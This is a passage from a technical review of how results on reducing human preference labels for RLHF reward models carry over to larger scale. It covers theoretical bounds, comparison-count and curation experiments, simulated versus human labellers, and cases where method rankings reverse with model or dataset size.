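A method that reduces the number of labels needed in a test with 1,000 comparisons, a small generator and a simulated labeller may help less in practice. The application may involve more comparisons, larger models, broader prompts and tasks, or human labellers instead of a simulated one. Each change needs separate evidence, because a result may hold under one but not another.

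### A ceiling on what comparisons can add

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much any method can gain from M comparisons. Their model has many possible outputs. Each output has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. The original generator picks among suitable outputs without any information about their rewards. The gain is the new generator's average reward minus the original's.

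The KL budget K, the largest divergence allowed from the original generator, limits the gain however many labels there are. For any quantity f, the average under the new generator is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original. Setting f to t times the reward's distance above its mean gives, for any positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

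The labels impose a limit too. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about the rest, so the generator can't do better than pick the best compared output that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of them do. The highest of N normal rewards is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and adding one uncompared output as a fallback makes N equal to 1 + 2pM. The gain has to respect both limits, so

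gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

If p is 1 and K is large enough not to affect the bound, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it by about a quarter, from about 3.9σ to about 4.9σ.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that the best output found by a simple scheme improves at the same rate. With M comparisons, labellers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) outputs, which gives a full ranking if the labels are noiseless. A thousand comparisons can rank 44 outputs, the best of which is on average 2.2σ above the mean. With 100,000 comparisons, the best of 447 outputs is on average 3.0σ above the mean. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead, ranking the outputs by their share of wins works nearly as well once the set is large.

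The bound also suggests how far to optimise. At p = 1, 1,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and 100,000 support about 12.2. Optimising further can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth in the experiment described earlier, in which a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. The prompts came from Arena users. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which the team split into 300 pairs. They tested ten versions of each proxy, trained on different numbers of comparisons.

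Each version chose among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The team recorded the highest average gold score each version reached at any n. They repeated the test, again without training a generator, using an idealised form of reinforcement learning. This method reweights the same answers by the ideal-generator formula given earlier instead of picking one.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation (R²) in the best-of-n results, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The results therefore rule out linear growth with the number of labels, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. At 13,400 comparisons, log M has completed 50 per cent of its rise over the range and √(log M) 54 per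 cent.

Statistical tests found no difference between the two curves for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels were noiseless. The choice of curve matters for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add a further gain equal to 74 per cent of that already measured if log M is right, and 59 per cent if √(log M) is right.

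The good fit is also weaker support for the theory than it looks. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of about 8. With p = 1, the KL budget would be the tighter limit beyond about 1,500 comparisons, yet the measured gains kept rising up to 300,000. The formula can explain that rise only if p is below about 0.005, and nobody measured p. In the model, a comparison also helps only when one of the compared outputs suits a later prompt. Every test answer in the experiment was new to the proxy, so the whole gain came from generalising to similar answers, which the model leaves out. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. On all four prompts the team examined, they had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

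### More comparisons or more prompts?

Because the number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons, the curve can't show which of the two produced the gain.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to as many as 11,000 mathematics questions. To separate the effect of more questions from that of more solutions per question, they either used every question and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question, and results improved almost linearly as they added questions. The labels recorded correctness rather than human preference, but the same is probably true of preferences. If so, a team that adds comparisons on its existing prompts will gain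 less than the curve of Aouad and colleagues suggests.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues reported a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. No threshold appeared in the newer experiment's curve, even though 1,800 comparisons covered only six prompts, which should have made learning harder. But only about three of the ten versions were at or below 2,000 comparisons, because the sizes were evenly spaced on the √(log M) scale. The proxies also came from Qwen3, a far more capable family than the GPT-3 models of the earlier study. The threshold was most likely specific to those older models rather than a general property of preference data. Training an old and a new model on the same few hundred comparisons would test this.

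### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, one gold model labelled every comparison, so all the comparisons were equally reliable. Real datasets grow by adding whatever data is available. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most of them containing prompts or answers written by language models. In an early version with 16 million pairs, they added 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set, and the resulting reward model did no better than one trained on the starting set alone.

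Unlike unchecked data, curated data kept raising scores as the dataset grew. Annotators verified some of the pairs, language models labelled more using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 per cent of the dataset's early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

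How people checked the pairs made a large difference. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators work on three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and trained a reward model on each set.

| What annotators had to work with | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
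| Also search engines and language models for checking facts and code | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation, so the 0.4-point gain from plain judgements could be chance. The gain from full checking is too large to be chance. In a separate test, curation by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Fewer than 20 annotators together judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, this came to between about $8,000 and $82,000. The curation of 26 million pairs relied on these judgements, so a modest human dataset can direct the use of a much larger one.

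Part of the benefit may come from making the training data more like the benchmarks. Annotators gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and skipped those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. This curation may help less when a reward model has to learn matters of taste.

Other studies also found that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every dataset size, and 10,000 pairs from it beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added prompts for training the generator. Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 per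 cent to 20 or 50 per cent made the results worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

### Larger reward models and larger generators

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models to find out what improves as this kind of training scales up. They covered chat, mathematics and programming, using generators with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters.

A larger reward model helped a little. With four answers sampled per prompt during training, a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the generator's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 per cent, and a 32-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised it to 53.5. But on AlignBench, a test of how well chatbots respond to users in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better generator. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human preferences, a particular risk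 when there are few labels.

With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the larger generator gained less. The average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter generator to 1.9 per cent for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit these methods. A stronger generator also has fewer mistakes to correct, so its gain would be smaller even if the reward model were equally accurate for both generators. Either way, an improvement measured on a small generator probably overestimates the improvement for a large one.

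More training of the generator didn't make up the difference. The reward kept climbing over more than 200,000 prompts, but scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off. These prompts needed no new preference labels, so the plateau isn't evidence that extra comparisons are useless. It does mean that a better reward model may barely improve the finished generator. Best-of-n selection produced considerably larger gains than reinforcement learning with the same reward models, so a small-data study that reports only best-of-n may overstate the gains from training.

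The evidence on reward models is more encouraging for small datasets. Shen and colleagues compared networks of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the largest gained least from each doubling of the data. A large pretrained network seems to need fewer labels to get close to its best accuracy. Data may also affect small and large models in similar ways. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers used a small model to select prompts, and training on these prompts improved a large model as well.

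### Prompts and tasks outside the training data

Shen and colleagues found that adding data reliably improved a reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the largest gains, 2.4 to 4.7 per cent each time the dataset doubled. On RewardBench, which covers other kinds of prompt, a bigger dataset often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Ten thousand pairs were enough to show which dataset was best for chat, reasoning or safety.

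A high score on one broad benchmark doesn't guarantee high scores on others. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on seven newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. Sixteen of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Developers had probably become better at scoring well on RewardBench in particular.

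The benefit of more detailed labels can also be limited to the task they cover. Hou and colleagues trained some reward models on labels for each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final result. At every size, these models chose better solutions on the mathematics test than ordinary reward models did. On science questions and programming, which had no step labels, the outcome depended on size. The 9-billion-parameter version did better than the ordinary reward model on programming and worse on science, and the 32-billion-parameter version did the opposite.

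This result with machine labels resembles what Ziegler and colleagues found with human labels in 2019. In their work, 5,000 labels were enough for cheerful prose, but 60,000 didn't produce good summaries. A result on one task gives little idea of how many labels a harder task will need.

### From simulated labels to people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether simulated results carry over to people. It ran the same methods twice on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, once with simulated labels for both training and judging, and once with crowdworkers for both. The simulated labels came from 13 combinations of language model and prompt, and the team flipped a quarter of the labels used for training. Each figure below is a win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

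| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting generator | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The four methods ranked in the same order in the simulated and human results. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two, but that includes finished models such as GPT-4, which are easy to tell apart. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94. The sizes of the gaps between methods matched less closely. In simulation, fine-tuning on the preferred answers did as well as the starting generator, but people found it clearly worse.

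When people judged the generator trained by reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels, it did no better than the starting generator. It won 43 per cent of the time, while the one trained on human labels won 55 per cent. A simulation can help a team choose a method, but the team still needs human labels for training.

The accuracy of a simulated labeller was a poor guide to how realistic it was. A single GPT-4 prompt matched people's majority choices about as well as another person did, but its answers were far more consistent than people's. A fresh GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people. Reward models trained on GPT-4's labels showed no over-optimisation, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, over-optimisation appeared and reinforcement learning did better.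 The noisy pool of simulated labellers reproduced both results. Small-data experiments with noiseless labels may therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method and to underestimate how many labels they need.

Label noise can also do damage that accuracy doesn't show. Shen and colleagues describe reward models as robust because most kept about 90 to 95 per cent of their best accuracy when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. But guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a model that falls from 70 per cent to 63 keeps 90 per cent of its best accuracy while losing about a third of what it had learned. The flipped labels also pushed predicted preferences towards 50–50, which means smaller gaps between scores.

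Language models match human preferences more closely on average than on individual comparisons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the pooled verdicts of three language models with human choices on 100 pairs of answers. The stronger generator's win rate was 66 per cent according to the models and 63 per cent according to people, but the two agreed on only 74 of the pairs. A win rate can therefore be close to the human figure even when about a quarter of the labels would train a reward model towards different preferences.

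*Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives a reason for optimism about its simulated labeller. The labeller was much larger than the generator, so its choices were more complex than the generator could easily represent, as human choices may be. This makes the simulation less likely to be too simple, but it could still leave out the differences between people. In the volunteer test by Shenfeld and colleagues, base functions learned from simulated users carried over to real ones, but the test covered only one way of using a few labels.

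### When the best method changes

Methods improve at different speeds and towards different ceilings, so their order can change. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled this by fitting a curve to each training method,

gain = G / (1 + (h/C)^B),

where C is the computing time, G the largest gain the method can reach, h the time it takes to get halfway and B the steepness. Suppose that B is 1 for two methods. Method A has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway after 1,000 GPU-hours, while method B has a ceiling of 0.6 and needs 3,000. At 1,000 GPU-hours, A leads by 0.25 to 0.15. The curves cross at 9,000, and by 100,000 B leads by 0.58 to 0.50.

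In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found cases of this kind. Some changes, such as to the loss function or the numerical precision of the last layer, moved the ceiling, while many others mostly affected how fast a method approached it. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. The fits were more stable when the team left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the earliest results are the least useful for forecasting. The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers to mathematics problems. With a learned reward model, over-optimisation can also make performance decline, and the fitted curves cannot represent a decline because they can only rise and level off.

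*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested for reversals between model sizes, using Qwen 2.5 models and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over an answer's length and doesn't compare the generator with its original version.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
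| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from last place to first, and imitation fell from first among these methods to last. The largest models used LoRA and the smaller ones full fine-tuning, but switching to LoRA at 3 billion parameters barely changed the results, so LoRA is unlikely to have caused the change in ranking.

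Much of the reversal comes from formatting, because the scores above count an answer only if it appears in the required form. Under a looser rule, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters drops by 4.9 points and imitation's rises by 3.9, which leaves them at about 81 and 80 per cent. Formatting also explains the low scores at 3 billion, since the untrained model scored 62.9 per cent under the looser rule. On a harder mathematics test, the methods at 1.5 billion parameters all scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems, not from people. The experiment shows that a ranking can reverse with scale, partly because small and large models differ in how well they follow the required format.

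The ranking of methods can also change with the number of labels. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), selection rules helped most with 150 labels. As the number grew towards 2,000, their advantage shrank, and in several set-ups random choice matched or beat them. In one set-up, random choice reached 90 per cent of full-data performance with 1,600 examples, fewer than any other method needed. A large random sample includes most of the kinds of examples a selection rule would choose. These labels were written summaries, not comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to preference pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent advantage for active selection of pairs when each method used the same number of labels.

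The result can also depend on the training algorithm. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, human judges compared generators trained on labels predicted by a small probe with generators trained on 50,000 original labels. The judges preferred the generators trained on predicted labels when the training algorithm was IPO, but preferred those trained on the original labels when it was DPO, by 61 to 22 per cent for one model.

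Research on pretraining data is mixed on how often small tests give misleading results. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same series of datasets. The choice of dataset affected both sizes in much the same way, although the small models used 175 times less compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports rank correlations below 0.75 between dataset rankings from small and large models at ordinary learning rates, and better agreement at much lower rates. Both findings can be true, because small models may separate good datasets from bad ones but put the best few in the wrong order, and those are the ones a team has to choose between.

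None of these experiments compared, at both a small and a large scale, methods for reducing the number of human preference labels needed. The ranking of these methods could plausibly reverse between scales, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

### Reading a small-data result

Measuring the gap between two methods at several dataset sizes is more informative than measuring it at one. If method A leads by 6 points with 500 comparisons, 4 with 1,000 and 2 with 2,000, the trend suggests a tie at 4,000. On that trend, A would not help a team that plans to collect 10,000. A lead that holds steady over three or four doublings is better evidence that A will still be ahead at larger scale.

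A reduction in labels may not hold outside the range of dataset sizes in which it was measured. A method that needs ten times fewer labels at 20,000 comparisons won't necessarily need ten times fewer at a million. The thousandfold gain discussed earlier is a projection and hasn't been measured.

The number of prompts in a dataset matters as well as the number of comparisons. Three thousand comparisons, each on a different prompt, are usually better than three thousand on ten prompts. The number of people who labelled each pair and what they could check also matter.

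A reward model should be tested under as much optimisation as it will face in its intended use. Before using one for reinforcement learning, a team can use it to select from a few thousand answers and have people judge only the selected ones, which takes little human effort.

The first thing to check about simulated labels is whether they were noisy, because noiseless labels can hide over-optimisation altogether. If the noise was realistic, the ranking of the methods is a reasonable guide to which methods will work with human labels, but the win rates and the stopping point are not reasonable guides to what will happen with human labels.

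A team that scales up only the winner of a small test can't find out whether the methods rank differently at larger scale. It is safer to run the two best methods and a plain baseline at the final model size, on a subset of the real labels. In Li's experiment, this approach could still have missed SimPO, which came last in the small tests. But a team that had used ordinary DPO as its baseline would have ended up within 2 points of the best result.
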